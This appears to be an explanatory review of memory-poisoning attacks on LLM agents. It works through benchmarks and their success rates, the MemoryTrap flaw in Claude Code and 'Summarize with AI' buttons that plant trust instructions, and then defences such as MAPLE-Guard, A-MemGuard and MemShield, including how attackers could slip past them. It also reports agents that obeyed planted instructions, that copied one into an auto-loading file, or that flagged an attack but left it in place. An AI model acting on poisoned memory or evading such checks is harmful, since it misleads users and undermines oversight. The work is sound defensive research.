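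An attacker can also plant errors deliberately. In *ER-MIA* (2026), the attacker chooses a question and plants one or two records that restate it and give a false answer. When somebody later asks the question, the false record matches it closely and can displace the correct one. The paper reports that one such record per question is enough to cause lasting errors, even in a large memory. If the store contains no correct answer, the model consistently follows the false one. This attack does not need the slow growth of the random-retrieval model, but each record targets only one question, which the attacker must anticipate.

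*Zombie Agents* (2026) studies attacks in which hostile text stays in memory even as newer text fills the context window or more relevant records replace older ones. The text enters memory once, and the agent's own memory updates keep renewing it while the agent continues to do normal work for its users. In the model above, such a record would have a value of w close to 1, so the bad share would grow whenever the agent retrieved two or more records per task. Rules for clearing out memory can make this worse. Lin and colleagues warn that a system that keeps recent or frequently used records may preserve hostile ones and discard genuine ones.

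### Why checks of single steps miss slow drift

The comparison of a poisoned memory to an employee's notebook, published in Homeland Security Newswire, comes from a study by Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague. They examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory, according to the colleague's article on the news site Stuff. The four types of attack were chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Backdoor and slow-drift attacks could pass checks that looked at one step at a time and become visible only in later interactions.

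A hypothetical spending limit shows how this can happen. Suppose the payments agent must ask a manager before it pays more than $500. An attacker plants records that suggest a slightly higher limit each time, and every new summary raises it by 10%. After ten updates, the limit is

$500 × 1.1¹⁰ = $1,297

Comparing each summary with the previous one shows only a 10% change, but a comparison with the original rule would show that the limit has more than doubled. A check when the summary is written may also miss the error because the agent has not yet paid anyone.

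In the Calgary study, some agents behaved more suspiciously at one stage and less suspiciously at the next, before the attack took effect. A test at the quieter stage would have wrongly suggested that the agent was safe, so the researchers recommend following an agent across a series of interactions. The article in Stuff gives no detection rates and does not name the models, so it is evidence that single-step checks can fail, but not of how often they do.

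A test designed to detect only gradual change would miss sudden jumps, which often occurred in the experiment on semantic norm drift.

### Drift without an attacker

The four mechanisms work the same way whether an error comes from an attacker or from the agent itself. However, an attacker can choose an error that benefits them, such as substituting their own account number, and can word the record so that agents retrieve and repeat it more often. Ordinary mistakes are not designed this way, but they can enter memory during any task.

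Some attacks leave no false record in memory. In *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on how memories form, Lin and colleagues report that an agent's later behaviour could change when an attack affected only which experiences the memory kept, or the order in which a model merged them, even though each experience was valid. For example, if the intake agent has handled three genuine changes of bank details and one fraudulent one, but memory keeps only the genuine cases, a summary may conclude that such requests are safe. An attacker could cause this omission, but so could an ordinary limit on memory size.

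When an agent's performance declines, an investigator first needs to know whether memory caused it. An agent may do worse in December than in June because its December tasks are harder. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) gives agents the same test requests after different amounts of ordinary use, so harder tasks cannot be the reason if the results get worse.

The comparison also has to isolate the effect of the suspected record. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested assistants that wrote their own notes on a chat in which the user made a passing remark, for example about anxiety or numbers. With the remark, 78% to 100% of the notes mentioned the subject, compared with at most 5% without it. Later answers left out important information more often than answers with no earlier chat, but much of that increase appeared even when the earlier chat did not contain the remark. For Gemini, the share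 of missing information rose from 16% with no earlier chat to 27% after a chat without the remark. Once the researchers allowed for this, the remark had a clear effect only on DeepSeek.

Investigators can also rerun a failed task with one record removed. If the agent now uses the right account, that record probably contributed to the failure. *DriftGuard* (2026), a detector based on a similar idea, estimates how much each retrieved record contributed to a change in behaviour. Removing one record may have no effect if several others repeat the error, so investigators would also have to try removing groups of records.

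Even a clear result does not show who introduced the error. To find out, the company needs the original input and a history of every rewrite. There was no attacker if Northgate's real e-mail contained the correct number and the intake agent copied it wrongly, but there was one if the false number was already in an e-mail that Northgate did not send. It can also help to run the same genuine messages through a fresh copy of the system. If the error appears again, the software can produce it without an attacker, although that does not prove that it did so the first time.

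The pattern of errors is weaker evidence of whether an attack caused them. Repeated payments to one unknown account suggest an attack more strongly than scattered wrong digits do, but agents copying a single accidental mistake can also produce the same wrong number many times. An attack and accidental error may also both be present, for instance if an attacker sends a tentative claim and the agents' own summaries make it sound certain.

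## Results on complete memory systems and deployed products

A researcher who tests the false Northgate record on a complete memory system could count the attack as successful when the intake agent stores the number 9032, when the payments agent retrieves it, when an agent repeats it in an answer, or when the money goes to the attacker. Attackers usually plant a record far more often than they divert a payment, so readers learn little from a success rate unless they know which event was counted.

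Yang and colleagues measured four events that could each be reported as an attack's success, all in the same runs of MemoryDojo, their benchmark. They sent malicious text to an agent with A-Mem through a single tool result. A-Mem stored the text in 98.9% of runs and retrieved it in 89.8% of later tasks. The agent carried out the attacker's goal at least once in 45.7% of runs, but in only 21.0% of later tasks.

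Four other studies from 2026 chose different success criteria or starting points. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) requires evidence of a harmful result, such as private data arriving at an outside service. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark unrelated to Wang and colleagues' attack of the same name, counts an attack as successful if the answer matches the attacker's. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) puts the malicious text directly into an agent's memory files and tests only what the agent does next. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) starts its test with an e-mail or a calendar invitation.

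| Study | How the text gets in | What counts as success | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | One tool result | The agent carries out the attacker's goal in at least one later session | 14.5% to 45.7% of runs, depending on the memory system |
| Chen and colleagues | A file or message in an ordinary task | The agent stores, recalls and follows the record, and a harmful result occurs | 50.3% of cases |
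| Gao and colleagues | A user's message, a tool result or another agent's message | The answer matches the attacker's | 62.6% of cases |
| Gadgil and colleagues | The researchers plant it in a memory file | The agent performs the attacker's action | 23.3% to 63.3% of trials, depending on the model |
| Torres and colleagues | An e-mail or calendar invitation | The agent acts on a false record after retrieving it | About 60% |

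### Where most attacks fail

MemoryDojo has 155 task sequences in four domains: office work, travel, banking and the chat service Slack. Each sequence has 3 to 60 sessions. Every session starts with an empty context window, so malicious text can affect later sessions only through memory.

Each MemSecBench case follows one piece of malicious content through an agent's memory. The agent encounters the content during an ordinary task and may store it. In a new session, a user who doesn't know about the attack gives the agent a task in which the stored content could do harm. In one case, the content is a rule that a smart-home assistant should share details of the locks and cameras with an after-sales group without asking. Chen and colleagues describe four configurations that all followed this rule and sent the details to a simulated outside service.

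They ran 310 cases on 24 configurations, which combined two agent frameworks (OpenClaw and Hermes), four memory systems and three models. On average, the attacks got this far:

| Event | Share of all cases |
|---|---|
| The agent writes to memory | 91.1% |
| The malicious content is in the store afterwards | 84.2% |
| The agent recalls it in the later task | 76.1% |
| The agent follows it | 53.7% |
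| The harmful result occurs | 50.3% |

The largest drop, from 76.1% to 53.7%, came when agents had the malicious record in front of them and did not follow it. MemoryDojo shows the same weak point. With unadapted text, only about a quarter of retrievals led to the attacker's goal in four memory systems, and about 14% did in Mem0. Torres and colleagues likewise found that 98% of their false records entered memory, while about 60% took effect. They describe the 60% as a rate after retrieval. For two of their four models, the agents retrieved about 94% of the records, which would put the whole attack at roughly

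0.98 × 0.94 × 0.60 = 0.55

The agents did little to keep malicious text out of memory, so their main protection was the model's judgement just before it acted. That judgement may help less against the Northgate attack, because an account number does not look harmful to the payments agent.

MemSecBench gives attackers some help because Chen and colleagues wrote the later task to offer a natural opportunity to recall the record. They ran each case only once per configuration. GPT-5.5, which helped write the cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which judged most of the events, were also two of the three models tested. The judge agreed with each of two human annotators on about 91% of 500 sampled records.

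Gao and colleagues ran the 1,227 cases of the MemPoison benchmark on ten models. The models answered 94.4% of the questions correctly when memory contained no false record. When memory contained one, they gave the attacker's answer 62.6% of the time. This rate ranged from 54.7% for GPT-4o to 66.9% for the newer GPT-5.

Gao and colleagues also varied how they distributed the harm. A single openly false record worked in 45.4% of cases. Several records that look plausible separately and mislead only in combination worked in 51.7%. For example, an attacker might tell the intake agent on different days that Northgate has two accounts, that the newer one clears payments faster, and that its number ends in 9032. Records that stay inactive until a particular situation arises, such as the end-of-month report, worked in 76.7%.

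### How the memory system changes the result

The next table gives MemoryDojo's results for tasks within one domain, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the model. For the last column, Yang and colleagues had another model rewrite the malicious text for each memory system, using feedback from practice runs.

| Memory system | Text stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Runs affected | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, adapted text |
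|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 98.9% | 89.8% | 45.7% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 24.7% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 16.7% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 14.5% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.8% | 86.2% | 38.7% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

Mem0 stored the malicious text less often, probably because it extracts facts and drops the rest. Graphiti, which keeps a graph of facts, stored the text almost every time but retrieved it in only a third of later tasks. Its search returns short facts about how things are related. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had stored an exact copy of the text, but its search did not return it. A-Mem searches notes on whole sessions, and Memora can follow links from a fact back to the original episode, so both often retrieved the text.

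Which system looks safer can depend on the measure. The attack affected more runs with Graphiti than with Letta, but about twice as many later tasks with Letta. Adapting the attack text changed the order again, because it tripled Letta's rate and barely changed Graphiti's. A test with one standard attack may therefore be a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who knows the system.

The order also depended on what was already in memory. Yang and colleagues loaded about 50 ordinary conversations into memory before running a sequence that mixed all four domains. Letta then retrieved the malicious text in 7.9% of later tasks, down from 55.7%, and the attack never succeeded. With Memora, the attack succeeded in 5.3% of later tasks, but at least once in 45.2% of runs. A mixed sequence has about 21 later tasks on average, so a low success rate per task can still affect many runs.

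A system can also resist one attack and be very vulnerable to another. Torres and colleagues tested ExpeL, which stores records of past attempts as examples. Their false records worked on ExpeL 28% to 63% of the time, depending on the model, which was less often than on the other four systems. But a standard prompt injection worked on ExpeL 92% of the time and almost never on A-Mem, Mem0 or Letta.

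The choice of memory system mattered less on average in MemSecBench than in MemoryDojo. The published rates for the whole attack range from 48.8% to 52.8% when averaged by memory system. Averaged by model, they are 39.8% for MiniMax-M3, 52.8% for GPT-5.5 and 58.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The two benchmarks probably differ because MemoryDojo counts every later task, including those that have little to do with the attack, so a system that retrieves the attack text in every task does badly. MemSecBench uses one later task that suits the attack, and most systems retrieve the record for it.

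These averages hide effects in opposite directions. Replacing the frameworks' own memory files with Mem0 lowered the attack's success rate by 4.2 to 13.5 percentage points for all three models on OpenClaw, but raised it from 34.8% to 48.7% for MiniMax-M3 on Hermes.

The same framework can also have very different attack success rates in different studies. In MPBench, the benchmark by Dash and colleagues, whole attacks succeeded about 5% of the time on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes. In MemSecBench, the averages are 47% and 53%. The two benchmarks used different models and attacks, so neither pair of figures is a stable property of the frameworks.

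### Agents that notice an attack but leave it in place

Gadgil and colleagues tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which keep long-term instructions and notes in ordinary text files. They planted an instruction to add code that prints the user's private login key, install a software package with known security flaws, or recommend a certain credit card, and then gave the agent a normal task. The table shows how often the agent obeyed in ten trials.

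| Model | Expose the login key | Install the unsafe package | Recommend the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

No model was safest against all three instructions. The columns are hard to compare because each instruction was in a different file, and only the file with the login-key instruction loads automatically. Rates based on ten trials also vary a lot by chance. When Gadgil and colleagues repeated the login-key test on Haiku as the start of a longer sequence, the rate was 60% instead of 80%.

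In that sequence, the agent did a related task, an unrelated one and then another related one. Haiku's rate for the login key rose from 60% in the first related task to 100% in the second. Gadgil and colleagues explain that Haiku became less likely to treat the harmful code as suspicious after reading it in its earlier work.

Opus never wrote the harmful code, but the instruction was still in its file at the end of all ten sequences. With the credit-card instruction, it typically warned the user and offered to delete the lines, but did not delete them. A weaker model that later works with the same files could still follow the instruction. GPT-5.2 never installed the unsafe package, but it copied the instruction into the file that loads automatically, where the instruction had more authority.

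*Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura and Güler, 2026) tested coding agents with project files that either recommended or demanded leaving out security checks. It used 36 programming tasks, run on Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and on OpenCode with two other models. Some agents flagged the file as an attack and still wrote vulnerable code. Claude Code mentioned the file in about two thirds of its final messages, but OpenCode mentioned it almost only in its reasoning, which a developer may never read.

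Deleting malicious content can also remove genuine records. In MemSecBench, agents also received a general request to repair their memory, which did not identify the bad record. They removed or neutralised the malicious content in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but did so without losing a required genuine record in only 56.1%. This second rate depended heavily on the framework. With A-Mem, it was between 87.6% and 93.3% on OpenClaw and between 21.2% and 48.9% on Hermes.

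In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil and colleagues also found that they could not easily get the agents to overwrite their own memory files by showing them hostile outside text. They tried this only in an early exploration and give no success rate. The result may also hold only for agents that treat their memory files as privileged. The assistants that Torres and colleagues tested processed every incoming e-mail for storage, which helps to explain why 98% of the false records got into memory.

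### The weakness in Claude Code

Cisco's researchers found a weakness in Claude Code that they called MemoryTrap. According to Cisco, a script in a software package that the user had agreed to install edited the memory files directly, so the attack did not depend on persuading the model to write anything. Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of these files into its system prompt. The script also changed the user's settings so that memory stayed on even if the user had switched it off.

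The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a certain phrase, and Claude Code followed it on every prompt. They then planted bad security advice. When they asked where to store a secret access key, the agent recommended putting it in the project's source code and gave no warning.

The researchers demonstrated the attack on their own machine, with no victims, and did not measure a success rate. Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50, which Cisco says "significantly reduces" the problem. Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts a machine's user and any script that runs as that user, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. On that view, much of the attack is ordinary malicious software, though memory made its effect last.

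The fix concerned memory that Claude Code manages itself. The experiments by Gadgil and colleagues and by Santos de Moura and Güler used project files, which are a separate route of attack. Anyone whose changes a project accepts may be able to edit these files.

### What attackers have done so far

The clearest evidence that these attacks are used in practice comes from Microsoft's *Manipulating AI memory for profit* (February 2026), which concerns marketing more than theft. Some websites offered a "Summarize with AI" button that opened the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request combined a summary prompt with an instruction to remember the company or site as a trusted source. Help Net Security's *That "summarize with AI" button might be manipulating you* (2026) reports 50 different requests from 31 organisations in 14 industries over 60 days.

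The count covers only attempts, so it does not show how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the instruction, or whether any later recommendation changed. It does show that real organisations used the technique on the public, which no laboratory test can establish.

Criminals have also used such attacks. Gadgil and colleagues cite a report by the security company Snyk on malicious add-ons for agents in the online registry ClawHub. The add-ons altered the agents' memory files so that the attack would persist.

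Forcepoint's work from August 2026 warns of a possible attack but doesn't measure one or report one that happened. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes the threat model, in which hidden text on a web page becomes a lasting "fact" that an agent trusts weeks later. Forcepoint illustrates it with an invented travel example and proposes checks. Pulipaka and colleagues' tests on live ChatGPT and Claude accounts are stronger evidence that such attacks can work on products, though researchers carried out those attacks.

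David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, thinks attackers do not yet use memory poisoning broadly (O'Flaherty, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, November 2026). His view fits the small number of known cases, but it may also reflect how hard such attacks are to notice.

Cisco, Microsoft, Forcepoint, Snyk and Conscia all sell security products or services, so they gain when customers worry about new attacks. Kasabji's assessment deserves some extra weight because it plays down the danger despite that interest. Torres and colleagues are academics, but they too present their own defence alongside their attack.

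### Applying the results to teams

All five studies in the first table measure the behaviour of single agents, and MemoryTrap was a weakness in a single coding agent. Idan Habler, one of the Cisco researchers, says in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* that a poisoned memory can spread to other users and to subagents, but he gives no measurements.

The MemPoison benchmark comes closest to testing a team of agents, because some of its false records arrive as messages from another agent. Such messages, along with tool results, misled agents more often than users' messages did. An agent may therefore be less careful with a teammate's claim than with a user's, but the benchmark does not test whether the misled agent passes the claim on.

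MemoryDojo's sessions resemble a team of agents that never talk to each other, in that they share a memory store and a simulated working environment but no conversation. In the mixed sequences, text planted for one domain also took effect during tasks in other domains with four of the five memory systems, though less often. By analogy, a poisoned record could affect agents with quite different jobs, but it would mostly harm those whose work it concerns.

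A team's overall risk could be higher or lower than a single agent's. In MemSecBench, 84.2% of attacks left malicious content in memory, and 59.6% of those went on to cause harm. Suppose one agent stores a record, a promotion rule passes on half of such records, and one other agent uses it. If the same rates applied, the attack would succeed in

0.842 × 0.5 × 0.596 = 0.25

or a quarter of cases. If the rule passed on every record and three agents each had an independent chance of acting on it, the figure would be

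0.842 × [1 − (1 − 0.596)³] = 0.79

Real agents that share a model and a memory store would make similar mistakes, so the second figure is probably too high. Direct tests on agent teams, such as MIMPA, are a better guide where they exist.

Agents in a team may also use different models. If the invented company used a cautious model for the intake agent and a cheaper one for the payments agent, the intake agent might recognise a malicious instruction in an e-mail and ignore it, but leave it in the shared store, where the payments agent would find it. Testing each model alone would miss this, because the intake agent's model would appear to resist the attack and the payments agent's model would never receive the e-mail.

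## Checking records when they are written and retrieved

The false e-mail about Northgate's bank account contains no instruction to the intake agent, so a filter that checks incoming messages for prompt injection finds nothing to block. When the payments agent retrieves the record 23 days later, its query is routine and the record looks like any other fact about a supplier. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes more generally that planting a record looks like a normal write and using it looks like a normal read, so no single session contains evidence of both. Dash and colleagues found that defences against prompt injection failed when poisoned records resembled valid facts or past experience. They recommend checking records when the agent writes them.

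A check made when a record is written has the same difficulty if it only reads the text. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark in which detectors based on language models missed 66% of poisoned memory entries. In tests with the MemPoison benchmark, checks at this stage mainly caught openly false records and were less effective against records that mislead only in combination or that stay inactive until a certain situation arises. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, a defence that scored how trustworthy a text looked failed in 68% of attacks where a false claim had gained authority from a summary, a trusted tool or repeated copies. Newer defences therefore also use evidence from outside the text, such as a record's source, its past results or its agreement with other records.

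### How MAPLE-Guard scores a record

Xiong and colleagues built MAPLE-Guard for teams of agents. It applies fixed rules when a record is written, retrieved, promoted to a shared store, or reused by another agent. None of the rules calls a language model.

The guard keeps three running values for each record. Usefulness reflects how tasks turned out when agents used the record, trust reflects its source and history, and hazard reflects how dangerous its content seems. The guard also computes a total risk from eight signals, each between 0 and 1:

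r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₈r₈

| Signal | What raises it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Source | An outside or unverified origin | 0.24 |
| History | Transfers between agents, promotion, outside observations | 0.20 |
| Claimed success | Words such as "verified" | 0.14 |
| Instructions | Wording that tells agents to reuse or prioritise the record | 0.14 |
| Fixed answer | Text that ties a question to one answer option | 0.12 |
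| Trigger | Signs of a planted trigger | 0.10 |
| Repetition | One answer option dominating the retrieved records | 0.04 |
| Author | Distrust of the agent that wrote the record | 0.02 |

### The Northgate record under these rules

Suppose the software correctly labels the false record, 9032, as coming from an outside e-mail. The source signal is 0.85, which is 0.45 for the outside source plus 0.40 for its external status. The history signal is 0.18 for one outside observation, and the author signal is 0.5 because the intake agent has no track record yet. The other five are zero, so

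r = 0.24 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.18 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.25

Suppose also that the record starts with a trust of 0.5 and a hazard of 0.15. The guard then treats it as follows:

- **Writing.** A total risk of 0.50 or more, together with a suspicious source or history, would put the record in quarantine, where agents cannot use it. At 0.25, the record enters the intake agent's private store.
- **Promotion.** The limit is stricter, at 0.34, and the record is still below it. But the guard also refuses to promote any record with an external status or a trust below 0.62. It therefore quarantines the record, and the payments agent never receives it.

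The same rules would block the real account number, 4417, because Northgate sent that by e-mail too. The payments agent has no account to pay until somebody verifies the number and changes its label.

If the software labels the false record only as the intake agent's own output, the source and history signals fall to zero and the total risk falls to 0.01. In the tests on AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps, a record from a successful task starts with a usefulness of 0.65, a trust of 0.78 and a hazard of 0.05. With those values, the false record passes the promotion check. The check made before another agent reuses the record would not stop it either, because it covers only whether the record is active and whether that agent may read it.

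At retrieval, the guard adds 0.8 times the usefulness and 0.5 times the trust to the similarity, then subtracts penalties for risk. Leaving out the penalties, which are small here, the false record scores

0.95 + 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.78 = 1.86

If the true record started with the same values and agents have since used it in five successful payments, its score is about 2.10. It ranks first, but the prompt has room for two records, so the payments agent still reads both numbers.

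After each task, the guard updates every record that the agents used:

new usefulness = 0.8 × old usefulness + 0.2 × R

R is 1 if the task succeeded and −1 if it failed. After a success, trust rises by 0.03 and hazard falls by 0.02; after a failure, trust falls by 0.05 and hazard rises by 0.05. If the company learns of the theft, the false record's usefulness drops from 0.65 to 0.32 and its trust to 0.73. If the software counts every completed transfer as a success, usefulness rises to 0.72 and trust to 0.81, so the theft makes the record more credible. The true number receives the same update as the false one because the guard does not identify which record influenced the payment.

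The retrieval check blocks a record whose hazard has reached 0.65 and whose trust is 0.50 or lower. If only these steps changed the two scores, it would take 12 failed payments to block the record, though its rank would fall sooner.

### Four checks against one

Xiong and colleagues measure defence success and damage. Defence success is the share of tasks in which enough non-attacking agents give a correct final answer (at least half of them on AppWorld). Damage, as before, is the share of the non-attacking agents' final answers that drew on a poisoned record and failed.

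Damage and defence success do not add up to 100%. In a team with five honest agents, three may answer correctly while two retrieve a poisoned record and fail. The task then counts as a defence success, although 40% of its answers are damaged. An agent that fails without retrieving a poisoned record lowers defence success but adds no damage. Neither measure shows whether the agents did what the attacker wanted.

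Without a defence, damage usually grew over the three rounds of discussion. On exam questions with the Gemma model and randomly connected agents, it rose from 45.0% to 58.0% and then 71.2%. With MAPLE-Guard, it fell over the rounds from 2.4% to 1.1%. On AppWorld with the same model, undefended damage rose from 30.0% to 40.2%. With the Qwen model, damage on exam questions rose only from 8.6% to 9.7%. Xiong and colleagues think repeated retrieval and reuse may explain the growth, but their experiment does not establish the cause.

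One experiment tested whether four checks work better than one by comparing the full guard with a version that checked records only at retrieval. Both versions used the same scores, the same data about each record and the same updates. The experiment used a simplified form of AppWorld, in which Gemma agents chose an action instead of carrying out the whole task.

| Topology | Defence success, four checks | Defence success, retrieval only | Damage, four checks | Damage, retrieval only |
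|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 92.7% | 65.5% | 0.0% | 11.4% |
| Chain | 82.5% | 41.8% | 0.2% | 52.5% |
| Tree | 86.8% | 79.5% | 0.0% | 20.1% |
| Random | 91.7% | 73.3% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| Average | 88.4% | 65.0% | 0.1% | 21.6% |

The full guard did better in every topology, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Each figure comes from one run of 200 tasks, and the chain topology accounts for much of the average. Without the chain, average damage under retrieval filtering alone would have been 11.3%. The full guard's extra checks are also stricter. Promotion has a risk limit of 0.34, compared with 0.48 at retrieval, and excludes all records with an external status. A retrieval filter with these stricter rules might have closed part of the gap.

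Checking records at promotion seems valuable. On LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories, removing the promotion check cut defence success from 73.6% to 60.0% and raised damage from 0.9% to 14.5%. Removing any of the other three checks did less harm.

### Learning from answers that a company lacks

The full version of MAPLE-Guard uses the benchmark's reference answers to check whether each task succeeded. A company that already had those answers would have little need for the agents. When Xiong and colleagues withheld the answers from the guard in the AppWorld comparison, average defence success fell from 88.4% to 67.7% and damage rose from 0.1% to 16.3%. The guard lost most of its advantage over the version that only filters records at retrieval, although that version still had the answers. The results without the answers are a better guide to what a company could expect,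 unless it has another reliable way to tell whether a task succeeded.

Another model could judge the results instead. *MemGuard* (2026), which is unrelated to *A-MemGuard*, describes a system that stores a verifier's judgements with each record and uses them to rank, merge and retire records. The system outperformed an earlier memory method in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, but these tests measured ordinary performance, without an attacker. A model's judgement can also be wrong in the attacker's favour. In Sunil and colleagues' trial of trust scores, 54 poisoned records received perfect marks.

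Even with reference answers, MAPLE-Guard sometimes failed. On InjectAgent, where hostile text reaches the agents through tools, it reduced damage with Gemma from 84.4% to 56.1%. PIGuard, a trained detector of prompt injection that Xiong and colleagues applied to retrieved records, reduced it to 32.3%. Such a detector is better suited to attacks that contain recognisable instructions than rules about a record's source are.

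In the tests with Gemma, combining the two defences also gave better results than PIGuard alone on both benchmarks where the combination was tried. On LongMemEval, defence success was 55.4% with PIGuard, 42.3% with MAPLE-Guard and 69.6% with both. MAPLE-Guard alone had the lowest damage rate there, at 0.7%, but also the lowest defence success of the three, so a low damage rate did not mean that the team of agents did its work well.

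Without an attack, MAPLE-Guard changed the share of successful tasks by −1.5 to +7.0 percentage points across five benchmarks and two models. The share fell on exam questions with both models and on LongMemEval with Gemma. Fixed rules are also fast. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, a decision took 1.3 microseconds with the paper's own fixed rule and about two seconds with a language model.

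But an attacker can study fixed rules. Several of MAPLE-Guard's signals depend on published lists of phrases that an attacker can avoid using. Three of the patterns never match anything because of how the software handles capital letters. The attackers in the main tests did not know about the guard, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that records designed to stay below each limit might get through.

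### Comparing lines of reasoning

A-MemGuard looks for retrieved records that lead to unusual conclusions. The agent reasons about the task once for each retrieved record, using only that record. A-MemGuard reduces each line of reasoning to a chain of entities and relations, such as "Northgate Paper → bank account → 4417", and scores each chain by how much it differs from the others. It drops any record whose chain scores above a set limit.

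The software saves the rejected reasoning as a "lesson" in a separate memory. Before the agent acts, the software compares the agent's plan with these lessons, and if one is similar, the agent has to reconsider. This is meant to stop an error from becoming a precedent for later tasks.

If the payments agent retrieves three records that support 4417 and one that supports 9032, the false record stands out. But if Northgate really has changed banks, the first correct record of the new account stands out in the same way. The software would reject it and save the correct reasoning as a mistake to avoid.

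Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard cuts attack success by over 95%. This figure is the reduction in how often poisoned records got past the retrieval stage in the hospital-records test. The effect on the final result was smaller. The table shows the results for AgentPoison, which writes trigger-based records directly into memory. Each range covers two models and two retrieval methods.

| Task | Measured at | No defence | A-MemGuard |
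|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | Retrieval | 100% | 0% to 2.1% |
| Hospital records | Final result | 100% | 6.4% to 36.2% |
| General questions | Retrieval | 20.0% to 37.5% | 0% to 17.9% |
| General questions | Final result | 28.2% to 53.8% | 18.0% to 42.9% |

A-MemGuard reduced the average success rate of an attack through ordinary questions, like MINJA, from about 66% to about 24%. Wei and colleagues also tested a team of agents that received misinformation. The team completed 80% of its tasks with no defence, 90% with a simple filter for improbable wording and 95% with A-MemGuard. This result is encouraging for teams of agents, but it comes from one small test.

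With this defence, accuracy on harmless general questions improved in three of four configurations, but on harmless hospital tasks it fell from 83.0% to 71.3% in one configuration and from 48.9% to 39.2% in another. Wei and colleagues call the loss of ordinary performance minimal. The other defences they tested mostly did worse.

Reading more records made the comparison more reliable. In one set of hospital tests, attack success fell from 42.1% with two records to 4.3% with eight. Each extra record needs its own line of reasoning, so eight records take about four times as much reasoning as two. *MEMSAD* (2026) contrasts this repeated reasoning with its own statistical check, which takes about two milliseconds when each new record is written and adds no work to later queries.

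An attacker can defeat the comparison by planting enough consistent records that they form the majority. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* describes such an attack and reports that A-MemGuard fails against it.

### Detecting coordinated writes

An attacker who plants several matching records may leave a pattern in who wrote them and when. Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, a paper at an ICML workshop, use that pattern without reading the text. For each set of retrieved records, their software computes

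- the share of pairs written close together in time,
- one minus the number of different writers divided by the number of records, and
- the largest share of records from the same session or other context.

In the paper's example, an agent retrieves four records, three of which the same attacker wrote a few seconds apart in one session. Three of the six possible pairs are close in time (3/6 = 0.50), the four records have two writers (1 − 2/4 = 0.50), and three of the four share a session (3/4 = 0.75). The software combines these values into a score of 0.91 and flags the set because the score is above the limit of 0.78.

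If the score is below the limit, a language model judges each record separately, and the software flags the set if any record looks too suspicious. Deshmukh and colleagues tested 48 combinations of models, retrieval methods and datasets. The model alone detected 38% of poisoned sets on average. The pattern check alone detected 99%, and adding the model's judgement did not change that figure.

The paper reports that MemShield needs 67.8% fewer calls to the judging model, but this saving probably depends on the test's mix of data. Each combination had 60 poisoned sets and 30 clean ones. If the pattern check flags 99% of the poisoned sets and 5% of the clean ones, the share that never reaches the model is

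(0.99 × 60 + 0.05 × 30) / 90 = 0.677

In ordinary use almost every set is clean, so by the published procedure the model would still have to judge about 95% of them.

False alarms would also matter more in ordinary use. MemShield flagged 9.6% of clean sets on average, and more than 10% in 23 of the 48 combinations. According to the paper's abstract, the results are within a statistical bound of about 8.2%, but that bound covers only the model's judgement, not alarms from the pattern check. If one retrieved set in 1,000 were poisoned, a false-alarm rate of 9.6% would produce about 96 false alarms for each poisoned set.

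MemShield does not cover attacks that use a single record, such as the false Northgate e-mail. Coordinated attackers can also hide much of the pattern it detects. Detection fell to 87% when they spread the writes over time, 73% when they used different writers, and 47% when they hid all three signs.

Honest agents can produce the same pattern. In the invented company, the intake agent writes every record about suppliers, and it may process a whole morning's e-mails in one session. The software would have to record the sender of each e-mail as the writer, because naming the agent would make all the genuine records look coordinated.

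### A certified limit on attack success

*SMSR* gives a mathematical limit on how often an attack can succeed. Its system first checks a cryptographic signature on each record to exclude records that bypassed the normal writing process. In the paper's tests, this reduced the success rate of attacks that directly wrote unsigned records from at least 93% to zero. But a legitimate user can still get a false record signed.

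The second part of SMSR reduces the influence of such records. The software retrieves a pool of m signed records, draws k of them at random, and has the agent answer from those alone. It repeats the draw and the answer several times. A judging model labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the software returns an answer with the most common label.

The limit rests on these assumptions:

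- The pool contains at most a known number of planted records.
- Every draw is random and independent of the others.
- An answer can be malicious only if its draw included a planted record.

The calculation then takes the worst case, in which every draw with a planted record leads to a malicious answer.

Suppose the pool consists of ten genuine records and one false one, and the software makes five draws of five records each. The chance that a draw includes the false record is 5/11. For malicious answers to form a majority, at least three of the five draws must include it, which has the probability

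10 × (5/11)³ × (6/11)² + 5 × (5/11)⁴ × (6/11) + (5/11)⁵ = 0.415

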